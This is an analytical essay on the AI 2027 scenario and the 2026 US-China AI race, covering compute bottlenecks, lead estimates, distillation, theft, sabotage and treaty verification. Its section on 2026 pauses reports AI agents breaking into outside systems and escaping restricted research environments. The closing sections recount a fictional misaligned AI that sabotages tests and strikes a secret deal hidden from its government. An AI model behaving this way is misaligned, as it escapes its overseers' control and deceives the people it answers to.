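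Their method does allow a rough guess at the exponent. They measure total research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending. One study they cite found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave compute with a weight of up to two thirds. The exponent would be lower if doubling the effort less than doubles progress, as happens when teams duplicate each other's work. The guess also depends on companies dividing their money efficiently between chips and people, which is doubtful when both are in short supply.

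Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more compute or human labour. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the current gain at around 9 percent. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15 percent. The gain has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Until that happens, AI companies need more chips and people to keep accelerating.

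Newer models haven't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines when AI labour can take over from human labour in research, but deliberately leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to later work. For the slowdown ending, exponents between about 0.3 and 0.65 seem most reasonable. The lower end comes from the more optimistic answers to the Twitter poll, and the upper end from the AI Futures Project's newer model and the spending shares. Nobody has tested any of these figures in a company where AIs do most of the research.

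### Compute or better ideas?

In the race between OpenBrain and DeepCent, the argument about bottlenecks is about whether the side with fewer chips can win through better research. Those who believe it can point to improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has fallen 700-fold since then. Sceptics reply, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* summarises it, that researchers needed compute to discover those improvements.

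Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the quality of researchers matters a great deal even when compute is fixed. Besides their survey, they cite the very high pay that AI companies offer top researchers, which would make little sense if research speed depended mostly on chips. The survey suggests that better choice of experiments could speed up research by a factor of 3.25. To gain as much speed from compute alone, a company would need 19 times as much compute at an exponent of 0.4, or 11 times as much at 0.5. OpenBrain's fivefold compute advantage is therefore worth less than the difference between a team with median judgement in choosing experiments and a team with the best.

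The usual real-world example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that could compete with o1, which OpenAI had released only a month earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the real gap was longer, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had a model about as good as R1 some time before releasing it. R1 is also better evidence that a company with fewer chips can follow a leader than that it can overtake one.

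In *AI 2027*, DeepCent gets close to OpenBrain by stealing Agent-2 and catches up only after OpenBrain switches to a weaker model. It never makes up for its shortage of chips with ideas alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe DeepCent's disadvantage early in 2027, when it has half of OpenBrain's compute, as "marginal but important".

Some ideas are also useful only with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. A developer without enough compute for the largest training runs would gain less from the same discoveries.

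At the speeds in the story, though, a bigger training run is a small advantage compared with faster research. If ordinary algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for training by two-thirds every year, about eighteen months of it would make up for having a fifth of OpenBrain's chips. With a 150x research multiplier, DeepCent could make that progress in under four days, if it had enough chips for the experiments. The shortage matters far more if it slows research. At an exponent of 0.5, it would cut DeepCent's research speed by 55 percent for as long as it lasted.

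Compute would become decisive if algorithms stopped improving. Some of Kokotajlo and Lifland's critics expect AI research to come close to fundamental limits soon after AIs take it over. OpenBrain and DeepCent would then end up with equally efficient algorithms, but OpenBrain could train larger models and run five times as many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the limits are much further away, partly because the human brain has known inefficiencies and AIs may at first be less efficient than people. That would give DeepCent longer to catch up by finding better algorithms.

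## How far ahead of China are American developers now?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when the slowdown begins. Most measurements from 2026 put the real American lead at four to eight months. But they compare different models on different tests, and on one popular ranking a Chinese developer came within about a month of Anthropic in July.

### Measuring a lead in months

To calculate the American lead, Epoch AI takes the Chinese model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index for each day since 2023 and works out how long ago the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

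The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it shrinks. At the end of 2025 the highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had become the first American model to pass that score in April, so the gap had grown to about eight and a half months. The scores are also uncertain, and the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max ran from about 140 to 153. A true score at the top of that range would put it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, and one at the bottom would put it level with American models from around the start of 2025.

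By this method, OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 would count as only about one month, because OpenBrain moves twice as fast as DeepCent. But that lead represents more progress than the real one, even though it is shorter, because research moves much faster in the story. With a 10x multiplier, DeepCent does 20 months of ordinary algorithmic research in two months. A seven-month gap today represents only about ten months of such research, even if AI already makes real research 50% faster.

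Public indices also cover only the models that outsiders can test. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April. Chinese developers have unreleased models too. If both sides hold models back for equally long, the public gap is a fair estimate of the private one, but if American developers wait longer, their lead is larger than the public gap. In *AI 2027*, the most important models never go on sale, so the private gap is the relevant one.

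### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Many of the newer figures are for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index.

People often treat the gap between open-weight and closed models as China's lag, because nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. At the end of 2025, counting only China's open-weight models made almost no difference. The best of them scored 145.26, and Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own service, scored 145.28.

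China's overall lag can be smaller or larger than the open-weight lag. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, China can't be further behind than that model, and it could be closer if a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed. Anthropic says Chinese developers are increasingly doing this, and Alibaba kept its recent Qwen 4 closed. But if an American company released the best open-weight model, the open-weight lag could shrink without any Chinese progress. That hadn't happened by late November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* still named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model.

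### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, which matters because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

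DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with the American models of early 2026. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released in August 2025, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best models. CAISI also concluded that the American lead was growing. The Decoder disputed this, citing an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that showed the gap staying about the same. It also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

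Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month American lead and CAISI's estimate of eight months date from about the same time, and both could be right. Epoch AI averaged over several months and many tests, while CAISI tested one model and included fields in which Chinese models are weak.

Hacking is the field with the most government data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported these figures without mentioning that they covered only cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later Epoch AI analysis, compared GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August, with earlier closed models. Its estimate of six to seven months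 is close to the top of AISI's July range.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see) in tests by Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. By that measure, Moonshot was about a month behind Anthropic.

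Moonshot's own results were more modest. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 hasn't caught up with Fable 5, even on benchmarks its own developer chose.

The gap was much wider on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers called the results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. They had also switched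 off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Percentage comparisons can make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a 2.7 percent gap between the top American and Chinese models. Inc. Russia cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had narrowed from about 9 percent in May to about 3 percent in the autumn. It gave the example of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test when Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

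A difference of a few percent can still represent months of work, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. On LiveBench, the DeepSeek model missed about 14 percent more of the available points than Anthropic's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against tracking the gap over time with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. On Artificial Analysis's harder index, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese one scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

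| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months (average since 2023) |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months (average since January) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, reported by NDTV | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
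| August 2026 or later | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models | 3–6 months |

The best estimate of the American lead in late 2026 seems to be about six months, give or take perhaps three months. Tom's Hardware also estimates nine months but gives no source. That estimate applies only if Chinese developers find it harder to copy American models.

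### Catching up by distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale and against the companies' terms. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The FBI and two other American security agencies made similar accusations that month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

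The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a distiller would have few good answers to copy.

Copying has become harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed people who say better safeguards have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and slowed Moonshot. One of them said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

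A developer can distil only from a model it can query. OpenBrain doesn't sell access to Agent-4 or Safer-1, so DeepCent couldn't copy their answers and would have to rely on its own research or on theft. If distillation accounts for much of China's recent progress, today's six-month lag is shorter than it would be if developers kept their best models secret.

### Could the lead grow to two years?

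Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put the United States "at least several months" ahead of China and argued that it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In the paper's favourable scenario, China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

This depends on government action. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, including on smuggled chips, chipmaking equipment and Chinese companies' use of foreign datacentres. It also wants a law making clear that this kind of distillation is illegal, and wants American companies to be allowed to share information about it. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have talented staff but too little compute, and have stayed close only through these loopholes. It expects the American advantage in compute to compound as AI takes over more of the research.

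Compute differs greatly between individual companies. Epoch AI calculated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

The government has since done part of what Anthropic asked for. Since 19 November 2026, operators of many overseas datacentres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to twelve or more.

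Longer gaps between releases could add months to a developer's average lag. Suppose a developer's new model is four months behind the American frontier on release, and its next one comes six months later. Its lag rises from four months to ten, averaging seven. If the next model takes twelve months instead, the lag rises to sixteen months and averages ten. With less compute, the new model would probably also start further behind. If it started six months behind, with the same twelve-month gap, the average lag would be twelve months, the bottom of Anthropic's range.

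China as a whole would fall behind by less, because its developers release models at different times and don't all depend on foreign datacentres. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign datacentres than others do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on Chinese hardware. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether that hardware can handle long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation slows the smaller updates between major releases, while a shortage of compute delays the long training runs needed for the next flagship model.

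Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to closed models, Chinese companies offer cheaper ones that customers can run themselves, and distillation lets those companies benefit from Anthropic's work without paying for the research. The policies Anthropic recommends would hurt its competitors. The claim may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

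Samm Sacks, who studies China's technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times in September that the gap was "narrow and fragile". She wasn't answering Anthropic directly, but a lead like that would be hard for anyone to lock in. The doubters also get some support from Kimi K3, which a Chinese company released only two months after Anthropic's paper, despite more than three years of export controls. Anthropic would reply that the controls leaked. The rule on overseas datacentres tests that explanation, but its effect won't be clear until the Chinese flagship models of 2027 appear.

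### How long have real developers slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, for weeks at a time.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a July incident, in which AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work.

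The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that both restarted on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's restricted research environments and found several ways out, which OpenAI then closed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use.

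On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. A month earlier, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations.

The pauses don't seem to have reduced the United States' lead over China, which is around six months. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days and affected only part of its work. Kimi K3 fell down the rankings during the same period. The pauses may have slowed OpenAI relative to American rivals that kept training, but it's impossible to tell from the rankings, because ordinary differences between release dates affect them too.

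There is also no sign that either company gave compute to a competitor, whereas in *AI 2027* the company that slows down receives its rivals' chips. OpenAI put some of its resources into safety work and used its own agents to test its security, but it hasn't published how many chips were idle.

The biggest difference is that OpenAI went back to training its frontier models after fixing its security problems, whereas OpenBrain discards its best model, returns to an older design and spends three months working with a weaker one. The real pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company could keep its lead while giving up a lot of capability.

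In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a longer slowdown that would buy "an extra year or two". He set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the AI companies, then coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

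David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had drawn the opposite lesson from Kimi K3 in July, arguing that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. The measured lead gives his argument some support. If American developers stopped for a year while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Americans would lose a six-month lead halfway through the year. Amodei's extra year or two would require either the larger lead that Anthropic hopes for or a slowdown in China too.

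## How could China's actions change the margin?

A lead of a few months is small enough for either government to change it deliberately. In *AI 2027*, China shortens OpenBrain's lead by stealing a model, and the United States slows DeepCent with cyberattacks. A war or a treaty could end the race.

### What China gets from stealing Agent-2

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and its models are too weak to speed up its research much. Chinese intelligence may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because OpenBrain will tighten its security once it notices the theft. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 immediately, which would make Chinese research nearly 50 percent faster, or wait for a better model. China waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research.

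The stolen weights are a finished model, so DeepCent can skip training it and immediately put as many copies to work on research as its chips can run. But it doesn't get anything OpenBrain learns after the theft. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and has Agent-3 by March, so the stolen copy soon falls behind.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on espionage and hacking, gives multipliers for both companies around the time of the theft. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5x in December 2026 to 4x in April 2027, which is 80 percent of OpenBrain's 5x. By August it reaches 10x, but OpenBrain's is 25x, so DeepCent's falls to 40 percent of OpenBrain's.

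The theft shortens the lead mainly by making DeepCent faster. At 1.5x research speed, a six-month lag equals nine months of ordinary research. At 10x, the two-month lag of August 2027 equals twenty months. OpenBrain is further ahead in research than it was before the theft, but DeepCent can cover that distance in a third of the time. The theft hurts OpenBrain when it slows down to rebuild its model, because rebuilding uses up calendar time.

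### What better security prevents

Dean grades security on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 protects against an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people and a budget of up to $10 million. Level 5 protects against a top-priority operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. To reach a level, a company must have a 95 percent chance of preventing an operation of that size from stealing its best model's weights within two months. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China steals Agent-2, and it reaches level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December.

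Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. Dean's standard for protecting them allows no more than one kilobyte of a month's most important findings to leak, whereas stealing the weights means moving terabytes. (Dean puts the difference at about a millionfold, but in the example of 1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes it is two billionfold.) An employee can also leak an idea from memory. OpenBrain responds by cutting the number of people with access to its latest findings from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 200 in August 2027 and 100 in December. Dean estimates that 20 of the 2,000 are leaking to China, then one of the 200, then none of the 100.

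These projections follow the race ending, but in the slowdown ending OpenBrain brings in hundreds of alignment researchers and many of its rivals' staff. If 300 of these newcomers saw important findings and 1 percent of the 300 leaked them, the rate Dean assumes for late 2026, China would have three new sources. China could then learn how Safer-2 was trained even if OpenBrain's precautions stopped it from copying the model.

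A leak wouldn't necessarily make the outcome worse, because DeepCent has no reliable way to align its models and a stolen alignment method might give it one. A stolen method for faster research, however, would only shorten the lead.

Security specialists who answered Dean's polls were pessimistic about stopping states from stealing models. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. Fifteen of the 27 doubted that the government could bring a whole frontier project up to level 5 in under six months, even with more than $100 billion. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has about ten months after the theft. The polls were small, and people who attend AI security workshops may worry more about theft than other specialists do.

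### How much sabotage slows each side

The President responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage at first, because DeepCent has already disconnected its main site from outside networks. Dean expects attacks to become more effective as AIs get better at hacking:

| Date | Ending | US slows DeepCent by | China slows OpenBrain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | before the split | 2% | 1% |
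| April 2027 | before the split | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | before the split | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | race | 40% | 5% |
| December 2027 | slowdown | about 25% | a smaller amount |
| February 2028 | slowdown | 40% | – |

The American figures include the slowdown from DeepCent's precautions. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of DeepCent testing its training data many times in case somebody has tampered with it. The threat of an attack can therefore slow DeepCent even when no attack succeeds. OpenBrain has to take precautions too, but it has more compute to spare for them.

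Dean took the size of the effect partly from a January 2025 poll of about ten people at a security session. They estimated how much better at hacking the American AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months, a slowdown of about a third. Their combined answer was that if the Chinese AI could handle hacking tasks that take an expert team one day, the American AI would need to handle tasks that take the team about 23 days. Dean reads this as an advantage of 10 to 50 times. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI has a fiftyfold advantage by December 2027, which is where the 40 percent comes from.

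In the slowdown ending, attacks slow DeepCent by the same 40 percent in February 2028, when the two AIs' research multipliers are much closer, at 200x and 150x. Dean estimates hacking ability from such multipliers. In August 2027, a wider gap, 25x against 10x, gives OpenBrain a fourfold hacking advantage, yet its attacks slow DeepCent by only 10 percent. By that pattern, 40 percent looks too high for February. Pooled compute might explain part of the difference, since OpenBrain can assign hundreds of thousands of agents to the attacks. The agents can also target what DeepCent's isolated site needs from outside, such as new chips and electricity.

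It is also unclear whether DeepCent's 150x already includes the effect of sabotage. Dean's multipliers do include it. If Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same convention in February, DeepCent-1 would reach 250x without the attacks, more than Safer-3's 200x, and OpenBrain's advantage in AI quality would come entirely from sabotage. If the 150x excludes sabotage, the attacks cut it to 90x, less than half of OpenBrain's 200x.

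Sabotage may stop working fairly soon in either case. Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach "a defense favoured limit" during 2028, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an older theoretical paper that they read as predicting the same. A defender can use its own AI to find and fix flaws in its systems before an attacker finds them. As AIs get better at this, fewer flaws remain to exploit. If sabotage no longer slowed DeepCent's research by 40 percent, that research would speed up by two thirds, without any new chips or ideas.

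### Could a bigger advantage start a war?

As early as mid-2026, Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. The US and China both move forces around the island after the theft. By December 2027, OpenBrain's pooled compute has made war a serious option for Beijing.

Taking Taiwan would be a slow way to weaken OpenBrain. In Dean's compute forecast, the world's stock of AI chips grows by an average of about 24 percent every three months in 2026 and 2027. If no new chips arrived for three months, the stock would be about a fifth smaller than otherwise, and OpenBrain would still have all the chips it had pooled. China would have to attack OpenBrain's datacentres to stop it within months.

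Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments would act to disable a rival's AI project if they expected the rival to gain overwhelming power from it or lose control of it. They could begin with covert hacking and go as far as bombing datacentres. Large datacentres are hard to hide or defend, so every government should expect an attempt at dominance to provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could discourage a reckless race if governments make clear what would provoke them and how they would respond.

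Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the nuclear comparison is difficult mainly because a missile launch is easy to recognise, while an AI project can approach superintelligence without any single event that outsiders would notice. A government could attack too early, over a false alarm, or too late. It also couldn't be sure how much damage an attack had done, since the rival might have copies of its model elsewhere.

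The figures in AI 2027 support some of these doubts. China's hacking slows OpenBrain by 5 percent at most, so a serious attempt to disable it would probably mean bombing American territory and risking nuclear war. OpenBrain's datacentres are also spread across the country, while DeepCent depends heavily on one site. A threat to bomb datacentres is therefore more dangerous for China than for the United States, even though China is the side that needs the threat to work.

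In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 warns in February 2028 that China might go to war if it realises that America is trying to win outright. The President races anyway, hoping that China won't fight, or that the two sides could make a deal before a war turned nuclear.

A larger American advantage is not always safer. It gives OpenBrain more time, which it could use to test its models, but it also gives China more reason to attack before the gap becomes permanent and DeepCent more reason to skip its own safety work. The danger depends on what China thinks the United States will do with its advantage. Pooling half the world's compute to support a slower, safer model could be fairly reassuring if China could confirm that this was the purpose, but otherwise it would look much the same as preparing to win.

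### How an agreement could replace the lead

OpenBrain needs a lead because DeepCent keeps advancing while OpenBrain slows down to be careful. If OpenBrain could confirm that DeepCent had slowed down too, OpenBrain could spend three months or three years on Safer-2 without falling behind.

AI 2027 describes four ways to check compliance with the kinds of agreement that diplomats discuss in December 2027. Spies and satellites could look for large training runs, but they might miss a well-hidden one. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is the most reliable method but leaves a huge amount of compute unused. Each country could register its chips with the other and fit them with tamper-resistant hardware that reports what they are doing. Officials could also take AI lie detector tests, though politicians would have their own reasons to oppose that.

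Both governments would assume that the other had hidden some chips. AI 2027 treats this as a minor concern in the short run, because a secret cluster with 5 percent of the original compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast. That assumes a compute exponent of 1. With the more likely exponents of 0.3 to 0.65, the cluster would run at between 14 and 41 percent of the original speed, if it had equally good AI. At 41 percent, a year of cheating would produce about five months of progress at the original speed. So if compute matters less than AI 2027 assumes, pooling helps OpenBrain less and a treaty is harder to enforce.

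Pooling could make inspection easier by putting most of America's advanced AI work into one project. But Chinese inspectors who checked only OpenBrain would miss the rest of the compute in the United States, which would be about 20 percent of the world's total and twice as much as DeepCent has.

The talks in the story fail because neither government wants to look like it is giving in, and neither fully trusts the technology. The United States then tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tracking hardware.

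*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could expose sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It proposes the agreement despite these drawbacks, arguing that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

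The AI Futures Project now recommends a deal too. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a verified agreement to ban runaway acceleration of AI research, followed by a decade of cautious work on alignment. The economy would still roughly double every year. Kokotajlo calls this the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

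Under Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would move their AI chips into licensed datacentres open to inspectors and put auditors in chip factories. AI companies would also have to publish their research ideas. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to arms control, because each country could take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

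Some readers of the announcement doubted that controlling chips would be enough, because somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Either government could then break the deal in secret, and each would have to hold back without being able to check on the other. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress for this reason, but one reader wanted much stricter limits on sharing discoveries. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make the discovery of such an algorithm less likely.

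Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections don't settle who ends up stronger. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. OpenBrain's pooled compute makes this problem worse. If both sides froze their compute in December 2027, OpenBrain would keep its fivefold advantage, and China would probably want some of it removed first. The advantage would also matter if the treaty later collapsed, because both sides would resume the race from where the treaty had left them.

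Official talks are at a much earlier stage. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. A channel for incidents could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't by itself let either country confirm that the other had slowed down.

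### What the lead buys in the July 2028 deal

By the summer of 2028, each side also needs to know whether the other's AI can be trusted, so checking chips is no longer enough. At the June summit, American diplomats say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China let them examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. It does agree to use older Chinese models to run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in China's datacentres.

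DeepCent-2 is misaligned. In its secret July deal with Safer-4, it wants computing power and resources for research that interests it, and it doesn't care what happens to China. The two AIs divide space through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a human negotiation, so the stronger American side gets more. DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in return for a few percent more.

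Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give the calculation, but a simple bargaining model shows how it might work. Suppose a war would destroy half of everything at stake and the American side had an 80 percent chance of winning the rest. By fighting, Safer-4 could expect 40 percent of the original total and DeepCent-2 could expect 10 percent. Peace would save the other 50 percent, and if they split that equally, Safer-4 would get 65 percent and DeepCent-2 would get 35. Raising America's chance of winning to 90 percent would shift the split only slightly, to 70 and 30. In this model, extra strength adds less to a side's share when a war would be more destructive.

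By this point, strength includes robots and weapons as well as compute. OpenBrain's earlier lead still helps, because the side with better AI can design and build robots and weapons sooner.

The AIs can't trust each other, so they design Consensus-1, an AI that puts enforcing the deal above any later orders. The new chips can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own AIs.

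The human governments have little say in the deal, and DeepCent-2 hides its secret terms from Beijing. Around 2030, China's AI systems help to overthrow the Communist Party. The Party's leaders were therefore right to fear in 2027 that they would never recover from falling behind. If they had foreseen how the race would end, they would have had a stronger reason to start a war in December 2027, or to accept strict inspections.

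The lead benefits Americans in July 2028 only because Safer-4 is aligned. In the race ending, a misaligned American AI makes a similar deal with its Chinese counterpart, so a larger American share would go to an AI that doesn't care about people.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also explores a less one-sided contest, in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, Consensus-1 limits Agent-4 to 25 percent of space's resources and the Chinese AI to 50 percent, and the rest goes to humans. The leading American company's AI could therefore end up with less than its Chinese counterpart.

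## How large a lead does the story need, and how sensitive is the outcome?

In a simple time budget, OpenBrain needs a lead of about two and a quarter months to rebuild its AI before DeepCent catches up, but its lead is two months. *AI 2027* doesn't include this calculation, so the results below are arithmetic on its numbers and not part of its forecast.

### The time budget

The budget uses three numbers:

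- L is OpenBrain's lead, the months DeepCent would need, if nobody interfered, to reach the level Agent-4 had in October 2027. In the story it is 2.
- s is the fraction by which American sabotage slows DeepCent. In December 2027 it is 0.25.
- D is the number of months the Safer models need to get back to Agent-4's October level. In the story it is 3.

Sabotage stretches DeepCent's journey from L months to L/(1 − s) months. DeepCent doesn't get there first as long as

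L / (1 − s) ≥ D

With the story's numbers, DeepCent needs 2 / 0.75 = 2.7 months and OpenBrain needs 3, so DeepCent arrives about ten days earlier. This is close enough to a tie to fit the story, in which the two companies are level in December and OpenBrain is pulling ahead by February. To tie exactly, OpenBrain would need a lead of D × (1 − s) = 2.25 months, about a week more than it has.

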